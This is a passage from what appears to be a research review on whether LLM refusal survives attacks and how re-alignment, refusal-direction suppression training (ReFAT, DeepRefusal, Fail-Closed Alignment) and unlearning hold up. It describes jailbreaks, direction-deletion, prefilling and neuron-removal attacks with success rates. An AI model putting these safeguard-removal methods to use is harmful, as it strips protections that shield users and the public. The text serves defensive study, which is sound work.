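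Yu and colleagues also tested whether safety training benefits from an existing circuit by letting it change only the neurons in the base model's refusal circuit. Over four runs on Llama, this reduced attack success from 50.3% to an average of 5.5%. Training the same number of random neurons reduced it to 20.3%. The existing circuit was a better place to add refusal, but random neurons making up under 1% of the total could learn much of it too. Re-alignment might therefore succeed even if it doesn't change the original circuit.

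### Bypassing unsafe experts

Safety training can also bypass the components that produce harmful answers and leave them unchanged. Mixture-of-experts models make this easier to test. Each of their layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Training could make such a model safe by improving its experts or by changing the router to avoid the unsafe ones.

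In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on OLMoE, an instruct model with 7 billion weights. They recorded which experts the original model used while reading jailbreak prompts. They then forced safety-trained versions to use the same experts while reading those prompts, but let them route tokens freely while answering. The table shows the share of harmless answers.

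| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, original routing | Targeted repair | Targeted, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the original routing lowered the ordinary fine-tuned model's safety by 38 to 46 percentage points, but the repaired model's by only 4 to 6. Much of the ordinary model's safety gain had therefore come from avoiding certain experts, though 27% to 49% of it remained under the original routing.

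The targeted repair retrains only the experts that successful jailbreaks activate more often than plain versions of the same requests do. It keeps the router fixed while retraining the experts, then trains the router to handle jailbreaks as it handles the plain versions. Tests by Liang and colleagues show that the repair lies mostly in the retrained experts. Returning these experts to their old weights cut the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts cut it only to 92%. Copying the retrained experts into the original model raised its share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%.

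The comparison somewhat favours the targeted method, because its router stays close to the original and restoring the original routing changes less. Ordinary fine-tuning altered the routing five to nine times as much, so some of the safety lost when the original routing is restored could come from general disruption, as the model is forced onto unfamiliar paths. Running the same test on harmless questions would show how much.

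The original OLMoE model also had its safety training intact, so both methods added to existing safety training. Running the test on a model whose safety training had been removed could show whether re-alignment repairs the parts that fine-tuning damaged or produces refusal through other parts.

### Dormant safety in reasoning models

Training a model to write out long chains of reasoning often makes it less safe. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, by Mingjie Li and colleagues, argues that this training masks the model's safety mechanisms without removing them. The group worked mainly with versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples. In two of these, safety prompts reduced harmful answers without any change to the weights. For example, prompts with demonstrations of safe answers cut the rate of harmful answers from 33% to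 17% in the Llama version and from 45% to 23% in the Qwen version.

The group then removed neurons important for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples. This made both models clearly safer, whereas removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. To restore safety without losing the ability to reason, the group trained each full model to match the pruned version's activations on harmful requests. In four reasoning models, harmful answers on the same test fell to 0% or 1%, and scores on two mathematics tests dropped by no more than two points.

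The pruning result fits the idea of masking, but removing reasoning neurons could also make a model less able to give a useful harmful answer. To repair the pruned model, the group recorded its activations with a reminder not to generate harmful content added to each request. The repaired model may therefore have learned to behave as if it had received that reminder, as the Dolphin models did with a refusal direction taken from their activations under a safety prompt.

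It is also unclear where the restored safety behavior came from. The group notes that the DeepSeek models did not start from safety-trained ones, so there may have been no original safety training to mask. The behavior could have come from pretraining or from the reasoning examples. OpenThinker-7B and a financial model are better tests of masking, since both started from instruct models. Their rates of harmful answers fell from 43% to zero and from 47% to 3%, respectively. But the comparison of targeted with random pruning, which is the main evidence for masking, covered only two of the DeepSeek models.

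### Which weights carry refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safer models into less safe ones with the same architecture. In their main pair, the less safe model was DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight reasoning version of Qwen, and the safer one was the same model after training on about 15,000 safety examples. The experiment therefore shows where later safety training put refusal in a model that largely lacked it.

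They tested the hybrids on 100 harmful requests that the safer model refused and the other model answered. Copying all the feed-forward weights made the hybrid refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. Copying the feed-forward weights also transferred over-refusal. The feed-forward hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless requests chosen by a similar procedure, and the attention hybrid refused 2.

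Copying only the feed-forward weights in layers 8 to 11, the most effective group of four layers, produced just 13 refusals. Zong and colleagues then added the groups one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. Refusals rose to 64 with six groups and fell to 61 with all seven. The effect of each group evidently depends on which others are present, so their contributions to refusal don't simply add up.

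Layers 8 to 11 also came first in all six searches on smaller test sets, which covered both the Qwen pair and a Llama pair. The evidence from the Llama pair is weak because no single group of layers produced more than 2 refusals out of 30. In one Llama search, no group produced any refusals, and a tie-break decided the order. The safer Llama model had also received instruction training that the base model lacked, so the copied weights reflected more than safety training.

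These layers are earlier than the point where Lee and colleagues could restore refusal in Llama, and much earlier than the final layer that Guo and colleagues identified. The results need not conflict, because a weight change in layer 8 alters the input to every later layer. Training can therefore store refusal early in the network even if its effect appears in much later layers.

### Telling reuse from replacement

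The clearest case of replacement is in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where an abliterated Llama model trained against updated probes gained a form of safety that did not depend on refusing. Ordinary safety training of OLMoE is an intermediate case, because part of its effect comes from routing around unsafe experts and part from changes to the experts themselves.

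The patching experiments on harmful fine-tuning provide the best evidence that a model could reuse its old refusal mechanism. They show that the later layers of an ordinary stripped model still work when they receive the right activations. But the researchers took those activations from the intact model. A model that relearns refusal from ten examples might learn to produce the same activations itself, or it might learn to refuse in some other way nearer the output.

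Neither Guo and colleagues nor *Safety at One Shot* tested whether the repaired models' refusals depend on the original model's refusal direction, which could be done by deleting that direction from each repaired model. If refusals persisted, the repair must have created or strengthened some other mechanism for refusing. If they disappeared, the repaired model would depend on the old direction, but that would not prove that the earlier safety training had survived. The base model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and may contain weak refusal circuits, so training it on the same ten examples might produce a similar direction.

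The test therefore also needs the base-model control, trained on the same data by the same method in several runs. The repaired model's resemblance to the original could count as evidence of surviving safety training only if it is closer than that of the newly trained base models.

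## Training refusal while its usual direction is switched off

A stripped model that relearns refusal can reuse its old refusal direction. To prevent this, several groups have trained a model to refuse while deleting that direction from its activations, so whatever it learns has to work without the direction. After training, they stop deleting it, so the finished model has its old mechanism plus anything new it learned.

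Deleting a direction also changes what training rewards. Suppose the loss would fall fastest if an activation moved by g = (1, 2), and let r be the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier toy example. With r deleted from the activation, only the part of g at right angles to r reaches the earlier layers:

g − (r · g) r = (1, 2) − (1.32, 1.76) = (−0.32, 0.24)

Training then pushes no component to write along r, so refusal has to develop elsewhere. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for neurons. A neuron held at zero receives no training signal, so the remaining neurons have to learn to refuse.

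In effect, each training step re-aligns a model whose refusal direction is removed only for that step. This simulates re-alignment imperfectly, because the model keeps everything else it learned from safety training. The method also prevents the model from rebuilding its old direction, which a model stripped by fine-tuning could do. These experiments can therefore show what refusal mechanism forms when the old direction is unavailable, but not whether a stripped model would rebuild that direction or develop another mechanism if it could do either.

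### Refusal-feature adversarial training

The idea came from research on jailbreaks. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), a different group from the *SafeEvo* team, compared a model's activations for harmful requests with and without four kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and restoring the usual amount of that direction made most of the attacks fail. Deleting the direction could therefore stand in for a jailbreak during training, which takes much less computation than searching for new jailbreaks as the model changes.

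Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and deletes the refusal direction in a random share of those examples. It also trains the model on ordinary requests with no deletion. The researchers re-estimated the direction every four steps because it shifts as the weights change. They trained a control model on the same data with no deletion. The table shows attack success when they deleted the direction from the finished models.

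| Instruct model | Original | Same data, no deletion | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

MMLU scores stayed within a point of the originals. For Llama, the attack success rate on plain requests was 7.6% with ReFAT and 4.9% with the control, so ReFAT's benefit appeared mainly under attack.

The ReFAT version of Llama sometimes began its answers in the same chatty tone as the original model did when its refusal direction was deleted, but then declined. Asked how to steal an identity, it opened with 'The old "don't do this" alert!' and refused in the next sentence. Refusal in these answers no longer depended on the first few words. The model still failed against some optimised suffixes, including one that made it answer in Italian and another that made it answer in slang. Yu and colleagues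 suggest this was because the harmless requests they used to estimate the direction were too uniform in language and style.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also disturbs a model's activations during training, but it doesn't target the refusal direction. An optimiser searches for the most damaging change of a limited size, and the model learns to behave well despite it. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B-Chat, although one might expect it to spread refusal over more.

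They compared three versions of the model: the original, one trained with LAT, and one trained against disturbances to its input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. For each version, they took the differences between its activations for harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of the variation in those differences lay along the strongest directions.

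| Version | Strongest direction | Second direction | Refusals after deleting the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Trained against embedding disturbances | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated refusal in two directions, which together held about three quarters of the variation. After deletion, the LAT model refused slightly less often than the original, though that gap is within the margin of error. The order of the three versions by refusal rate fits Labunets's finding about stable rank, which is roughly 1 divided by the strongest direction's share. Stable rank was about 1.9 for LAT, 2.0 for the original and 2.3 for the third version, which kept the most refusals. Three versions of one model are too few to confirm the link.

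The LAT model resisted deletion of the original model's refusal direction better than the original model did. But deleting the LAT model's own refusal direction was the most effective attack on all three versions. A model can therefore stop depending on its old direction and become just as dependent on a new one. Researchers testing whether re-aligned safety is harder to remove need to delete both the original direction and one estimated from the re-aligned model.

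### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ran both of these tests on their method, DeepRefusal. During training, they deleted the usual refusal direction at randomly chosen tokens within randomly chosen layers. Each layer and each token had a 0.5 probability of being chosen, so the deletion affected an average of a quarter of all layer and token combinations. The model therefore had to learn to refuse with the direction missing at many different points. Following Qi and colleagues, they also trained the model to refuse even after the start of a harmful answer.

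Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal computes the refusal direction once, before training. Xie and colleagues checked that it controlled refusal both when added and when deleted, as Arditi and colleagues had done. They also tried updating the direction during training, but it was unstable and often failed these checks. Deleting a direction that doesn't control refusal could damage other abilities without forcing the model to find a new way to refuse.

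The paper trains four instruct models with LoRA on 2,000 harmful requests and 4,500 harmless ones, and compares the results with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table shows attack success for the three models with complete results.

| Model | Attack | Instruct model | Refusal training | Refusal training with turn-back examples | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Delete the original direction | 92.5% | 70.8% | 76.6% | 0.4% |
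| | Delete the model's own direction | 92.5% | 83.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% |
| | Prefilling | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Delete the original direction | 90.4% | 20.7% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| | Delete the model's own direction | 90.4% | 73.3% | 80.6% | 36.9% |
| | Prefilling | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 7B | Delete the original direction | 78.9% | 75.6% | 76.6% | 1.3% |
| | Delete the model's own direction | 78.9% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 0.0% |
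| | Prefilling | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In Llama 2, deleting the original direction had no effect after DeepRefusal, but deleting a newly estimated one still produced harmful answers more than a third of the time. Some of the model's refusal had evidently moved to a new direction that was also easy to delete. For the fourth model, Mistral 7B, the researchers took the direction from the version with ordinary refusal training. The DeepRefusal version resisted deletion of that direction but still failed 73.5% of the time against a jailbreak that hides requests in code.

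The amount of deletion mattered a great deal. In the next table, only the probability used to choose layers and tokens changes. The last column gives Llama 3's refusal rate on harmless requests chosen to provoke over-refusal.

| Probability | Share of layer–token combinations affected | Attack success, original direction deleted | Attack success, own direction deleted | Harmless requests refused |
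|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At a deletion probability of 0.3, the model had largely stopped depending on its original direction, but deleting its new one removed refusal almost as easily as before. Refusal survived both tests only at 0.5. Training can therefore change how a model refuses without making refusal harder to remove, and a re-aligned model that resisted the original attack could still fail if the direction were estimated again. Higher probabilities also made the model refuse more harmless requests, nearly half of them at the highest setting. Even at the chosen setting, Llama 3's conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, compared with 6.27 after ordinary refusal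 training.

A variant of DeepRefusal that updated the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does, performed badly. Attacks that deleted the model's own refusal direction succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues report for ReFAT on the same Llama model. Prefilling attacks succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% against standard DeepRefusal, so something besides the choice of direction may have gone wrong. But another group also could not reliably reproduce ReFAT's published results, so those results should be treated with caution.

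### Fail-Closed Alignment

That other group, Coalson and Hong (2026), want refusal to be "fail-closed", as they describe in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. A fail-closed system denies access when one of its parts breaks. For a language model, this means having several mechanisms that can each make it refuse if the others fail. Most current models fail open, since removing one direction is enough to make them comply.

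With this kind of redundancy, an attacker has to disable every mechanism that can produce refusal. Refusal could instead be spread across many components that all have to work, in which case disabling any one of them would stop it. If an attack disabled each of three redundant mechanisms half the time, independently, it would disable all three only one time in eight. If it tended to disable them together, having three would add little.

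Coalson and Hong try to build redundancy over ten rounds of training. In each round they find a direction that currently controls refusal, delete it along with every direction found in earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse without any of them.

Three-number activations are enough to show why the earlier directions need care. Suppose the first direction is r₁ = (1, 0, 0), the second is r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a harmful request produces the activation (5, 4, 3). In the first round, deleting r₁ leaves (0, 4, 3), and the model learns to refuse using the other two numbers. In the second round, the researchers find r₂. If they deleted only r₂, the result would be

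(5, 4, 3) − 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.28, −0.96, 3)

This still contains some of r₁, so the model could go back to its first mechanism. Deleting r₁ and then r₂ doesn't solve the problem, because the second step turns (0, 4, 3) into (−1.92, 1.44, 3), which contains r₁ again. Removing one direction can reintroduce the other because the two are not at right angles.

The solution is to delete the whole span of r₁ and r₂, meaning every direction that can be made by combining them. Subtracting the part of r₂ that lies along r₁ leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which scales to (0, 1, 0) at length 1. Deleting both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) reduces the activation to (0, 0, 3). In the next step, the model has to learn to refuse using only the third number. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so deleting ten directions leaves most of the space available for a new mechanism.

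The deletion applies only to harmful requests. Training keeps the model's outputs on harmless requests close to the original's. The example refusals come from the original model, because refusals written by another model can teach a new style along with a new mechanism.

### How many mechanisms emerge

Each round finds a direction, but Coalson and Hong accept a new one even if almost all of it lies within the span of the earlier ones. Finding ten directions therefore does not prove that the model has ten ways to refuse, so Coalson and Hong measured what the directions do.

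In Llama 3 8B, five directions each reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80% when added alone, and three of those reduced it to below 10%. Six directions in Gemma-2-2B and four in Gemma-2-9B also brought compliance below 80%. In Llama, the first five directions were clearly more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The last five were hardly active, and the researchers suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture.

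The researchers then deleted the directions cumulatively, starting with the first. Deleting all ten raised attack success in Llama only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a control model, deleting just the latest direction in each round, as in the flawed version of the toy example. Adding directions had a fairly similar effect on this model, with five again reducing compliance to below 80%. But deleting its directions one after another raised attack success to 97%. Several directions could trigger refusal in the control model, but it had no working backup once they were deleted.

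This is strong evidence of redundancy, but it doesn't establish that the ten directions are independent. The final round trains the model under this same deletion, so the test is close to a repeat of the training. When the model refuses with all ten directions deleted, something other than those ten must be causing the refusal, and nobody has identified it. Coalson and Hong base their claim of independence on adding the directions and on deleting them cumulatively, which is a looser standard than Wollschläger and colleagues set.

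Two automated jailbreaks that rewrite requests weakened the first two directions in Llama by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%. Optimised suffixes weakened all five by only 10% to 15%. The mechanisms therefore tend to weaken together, though not equally, so they protect the model better than a single mechanism would, but less well than five independent ones.

### Robustness and over-refusal

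A new attacker would not know which directions the training had used and would have to estimate one from the finished model. Coalson and Hong estimated directions in two ways, by comparing average activations and by optimising a direction to control refusal. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the attack success rate averaged over deleting each of these two directions. The second is the share of 50 harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that the model answered with nothing deleted. Augmented refusal training uses examples in which a response starts to give a harmful answer and then refuses.

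| Model | Original | Augmented refusal training | DeepRefusal | Fail-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.0%, 72% | 3.8%, 30% | 1.8%, 60% | 0.8%, 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5%, 98% | 9.0%, 26% | 26.8%, 70% | 8.5%, 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.0%, 98% | 3.0%, 40% | 11.0%, 34% | 0.8%, 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.0%, 100% | 32.5%, 100% | 7.8%, 62% | 0.0%, 76% |

Fail-Closed Alignment gave the lowest attack success for all four models, but the optimised direction still succeeded 17.0% of the time against Llama 3. Compared with its developers' own tests, DeepRefusal did worse here on Llama 3 and much better on Llama 2, so results for the same method can vary widely between research groups.

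Across five models and six jailbreaks, attack success averaged 1.6% after Fail-Closed training. The averages for the original models ranged from 10.9% to 47.5%. DeepRefusal averaged 3.3% and LAT 2.1%, and Fail-Closed's small lead over LAT could be due to chance. But on Gemma-2-9B, requests with their words in reverse order still succeeded 21.5% of the time.

General ability hardly changed. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by less than a point in every model, and all five still answered more than 96% of ordinary instructions. The main drawback was that some models refused more requests that only sound harmful. The share of these requests answered fell by 26 percentage points in Llama 2 and 24 in Gemma-2-9B, but by only 6 in Llama 3, and it rose by 2 in Qwen2.5-14B.

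Redundancy could also make a model's mistakes harder to correct. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found that none of their training methods spread refusal over many components while also preserving general ability and keeping safety behaviour correctable through small, targeted edits. If a developer weakened one direction to reduce over-refusal, a model with several backup mechanisms might keep refusing.

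### Suppression or more training

All of these models received extra safety examples, which alone might make them harder to strip of refusal. DeepRefusal has the cleanest control for this. When Llama 3 was trained on the same data in the same way, but with the probability of deleting the direction during training set to 0, attacks that deleted the model's own refusal direction still succeeded 77.7% of the time. With the probability set to 0.5, they succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, so the difference comes from suppressing the direction during training. ReFAT's control supports the same conclusion.

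Fail-Closed Alignment provides less direct evidence. Its control that deleted only the latest direction used the same data and number of rounds, so the control's 97% attack success shows the value of suppressing all the earlier directions too. But that control also trained with a direction suppressed, and the experiment has no condition with ten rounds of training and no suppression, which would isolate the effect of the extra training. The amount of data seems to matter little. Gemma-2-2B trained on a quarter of the examples in each round had an average jailbreak success of 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the full set and 40.9% for the original model.

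In the table, augmented refusal training protected three of the four models against deletion nearly as well as Fail-Closed training did, without suppressing any direction. However, those three models answered only 26% to 40% of the harmless prompts. The fourth, Gemma-2-9B, still answered all of them, but its refusals remained easy to remove. A model can evidently become resistant to deletion by refusing too much, while suppression gives similar protection with less over-refusal.

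Gemma-2-9B also still depended on one direction after augmented training. Reversing the words of a request reduced the model's activation along that direction by 96.4% and produced harmful answers 82.0% of the time. Restoring the direction cut the rate of harmful answers to zero, while adding a random direction of the same size left it at 80.0%.

Labunets made refusal harder to delete by varying only the opening words of refusals. Varied openings cannot explain the main differences here, though, because DeepRefusal's zero-probability control and the control for Fail-Closed Alignment were both trained on the same refusal texts as the full methods.

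The benefit therefore seems to come from training under suppression, which agrees with Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's result for safety neurons. This doesn't show that the same training would work better on a stripped model than on an intact one, because ReFAT, DeepRefusal and Fail-Closed Alignment all started from intact instruct models, and the original refusal mechanism was available again when training ended. A model that had permanently lost that mechanism would have one fewer way to refuse.

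### Prefilling, neurons and fine-tuning

A model with backup mechanisms for refusing can still continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Llama 3 kept refusing with ten directions deleted, but it gave harmful answers between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time when Coalson and Hong prefilled the start of a compliant answer. The other models did better, and the average rate of harmful answers after prefilling fell from 49.6% to 21.7% across all five. Without its turn-back examples, DeepRefusal also protected Llama 3 from deletion of its refusal direction, but prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time. A model seems to need training to interrupt harmful answers as well as backup mechanisms for refusing at the start.

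The protection against removing directions carried over better to attacks that remove neurons. Coalson and Hong removed neurons that mattered for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. Three of the four original models reached attack success of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general benchmarks. The Fail-Closed models lost about 19% before any of them reached that level.

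Fine-tuning is the hardest test of the claim that this safety is deeper, and it has not been tried. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning attacks, and neither Yu and colleagues nor Coalson and Hong report any. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tunes aligned models on just ten harmful examples, and running the same attack on a Fail-Closed model would be a simple first check.

There is little reason to expect backup refusal mechanisms to stop fine-tuning from removing refusal. Deletion removes only the directions an attacker has chosen, whereas fine-tuning on harmful answers acts on whatever is currently causing refusal. If one mechanism weakens and a backup takes over, the model still refuses, the training loss stays high, and the next updates weaken the backup. Having several mechanisms might slow removal without preventing it.

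*INSEP* raises an objection that applies to deletion itself. Training against one estimate of the refusal direction ties the protection to that estimate, and an attacker can make another from different prompts, layers or tokens. DeepRefusal's results at a probability of 0.3 support this objection, while its results at 0.5 show that enough suppression can protect against at least some new estimates. Fail-Closed Alignment goes further by suppressing many directions, but when Coalson and Hong estimated new directions from the finished models, they deleted them only one at a time. Newer attacks that estimate and delete several directions together would test more directly whether the backup mechanisms survive an attacker who looks for them.

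## How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model, such as facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. A model that no longer shows the knowledge may have lost it or may only be suppressing it. To find out which, researchers measure how quickly the model relearns the knowledge, often comparing it with a model that never had it. Re-alignment raises the same question about refusal, but the studies that restored refusal with ten examples or fewer had no such control.

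### Facts that nobody can guess

A short relearning time is hard to interpret by itself. If an unlearned model answers a question correctly after 20 training steps on that question, it may have known the answer all along or may have just learned it. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by testing the model on facts that they left out of the retraining.

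They chose independent facts, so that knowing some does not help in guessing the rest. After making a model unlearn all of them, they retrained it on four fifths and tested it on the remaining fifth. Roger's *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) explains that the retraining should make the model attempt to answer again. Retraining cannot teach the model the years of events that are missing from the retraining data, so correct answers about the held-out events must come from knowledge still in the weights. Hinton and Plaut's random pairings were also independent, so relearning some could not help in guessing the others.

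The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. One raises the model's error on the unwanted facts while keeping it low on other text. Another, RMU, pushes the model's activations in a random direction when it reads unwanted material. The last trains the model on wrong answers. Each retraining used 628 questions, with 157 held out, and the result was

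recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Recovery was at least 88% for every method and all three sets of facts. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

The results were different for a fourth set, the birth years of invented people, which the model had learned in an extra round of fine-tuning. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. The questions were multiple choice, so a model could get some right by guessing, and one that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy at most about four points higher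 than that.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but the result is a reason to be cautious about applying findings on unlearning to refusal. Safety training is also a late and comparatively small part of training, so it may be easier to erase completely than knowledge from pretraining.

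A low recovery rate does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because each fact might be hidden in a separate place that retraining on other facts would not reach. To see how well the test detects hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger taught a model birth years by training only its lower layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only its upper layers. The lower layers therefore still held the information. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining on some of them.

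### Equal outputs, unequal relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used the control that re-alignment studies lack, a model that had never learned the unwanted skill, which they call an oracle. (This Lee is not the lead author of *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*.) They could make oracles because they trained small models from scratch. In one experiment, a reference model with 100 million weights learned English and Korean, while its oracle learned only English. In another, a reference model with 300 million weights learned all four arithmetic operations, while its oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

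They then trained the reference model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both wanted and unwanted material. This is an idealised form of unlearning, because the target is the real behaviour of a model without the skill. They trained a randomly initialised model in the same way. By the end, both models had a KL divergence from the oracle close to zero.

| Model | Had it learned the unwanted skill? | Outputs before relearning | Relearning |
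|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | No | The standard | Slow |
| Reference model, trained to match | Yes | Almost the same | Fast |
| New model, trained to match | No | Almost the same | Slow |

Lee and colleagues retrained each model on the unwanted material for up to 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and plotted the best result an attacker could have reached by each step. In both Korean and arithmetic, the former reference model's curve pulled away from the other two early on, while the new model's curve stayed close to the oracle's. The order was the same at every learning rate. The attacks were strong, and one of the paper's authors points out in the forum discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that even the oracle reached 50% in arithmetic, so slow relearning here does not mean that a model failed to learn.

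Two models can therefore behave almost identically and still differ greatly in how fast they learn something. Similarly, a stripped model and a base model with equal attack success rates could hold very different amounts of old safety training. The former reference model had trained for longer in total than the other two, which weakens the comparison. A control that had first learned another language, like the one in Plantinga and colleagues' speech experiment, would show how much of the former reference model's speed came from Korean in particular.

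### A fresh student and its cost

An oracle is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues next used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. They trained a new model to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation. The most successful teacher came from a method that trains a model to assign equal probability to every token when it reads unwanted material. This method cut accuracy in multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, and in addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%.

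The students relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The improvement was smallest for the arithmetic model unlearned with RMU, which still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and only 62% of the other problems. When a teacher suppresses the skill poorly, its probabilities still reflect the skill, and the student can learn it from them.

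Training a new model is expensive. As a compromise, the researchers damaged the unlearned model's weights and let distillation repair them:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The value of α ranges from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which discards everything it had learned. With α at 0.6, β at 0.1 and a noise value of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.21. Damaging the model more made relearning slower, but the model then needed more training to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

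In the forum discussion, one commenter called the results underwhelming because closing even half the gap between ordinary unlearning and training on filtered data took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. An author replied that developers probably have faster ways to distil, and that the percentages are more useful for comparing amounts of damage than as exact estimates of compute.

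The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model, when the target was hazardous knowledge. An α of 0.25 slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score from 55% to 49%, and the overall trade-off was no better than that of rival methods. With an α of 0.6, the score stayed at 25%, no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to too little training, since they could distil on only 0.015% as much text as the model had seen in pretraining.

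*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues that unlearning leaves the structure behind an ability in place and breaks only its link to the output, so a little training reconnects it. Its lead author suspects that no low-compute method will remove an ability robustly. The experiments on Korean and arithmetic fit this view, but Deeb and Roger's experiment on birth years looks like a counterexample, because two low-compute methods left almost nothing that retraining could recover. The robustness of unlearning probably depends as much on how deeply the model learned something as on the unlearning method.

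### Recovery in a network small enough to read

Nobody can look at a large model's weights and see whether a fact is still there. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, worked with two-layer networks in which this is possible. In a typical case, the network receives 16 on/off inputs and has to answer yes when every input in at least one of four groups is on. Each group, called a clause, represents a concept, and its pattern is visible in the first layer's weights.

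Researchers erased a clause from a network in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to get the clause wrong. The task-vector method works out how extra training on the clause would change the weights and applies the opposite change. In distillation, a new network learns from the old one without any examples of the clause. The table gives the median number of passes over the training data, up to a limit of 60, before the network detected the erased clause 80% of the time.

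| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% of runs never) |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never |

After gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the clause's weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, so the knowledge was still there. In the distilled network, they were at right angles to the original weights. The erased clause could come back even when the network trained only on other clauses, as long as the old weights remained in place.

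The distilled network also shows how a control can mislead. Using it as the reference in the savings formula gives gradient ascent savings of (17 − 7) / 17, or 59%. But the distilled network never relearned the clause from the full data, even though those data included it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new arrangement of weights had little room for another clause. When a control is unusually hard to train, any other model seems to retain more than it does. A base model that has not yet learned to follow instructions could inflate the savings for refusal in the same way.

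Kodama and colleagues also asked how training on unrelated clauses could bring back the erased one. Random drift might have undone a slight erasure, or the training might have pulled the weights back the way they came. They compared the change during recovery with the change during erasure:

parallel fraction = length of the recovery change along the line of erasure / total length of the recovery change

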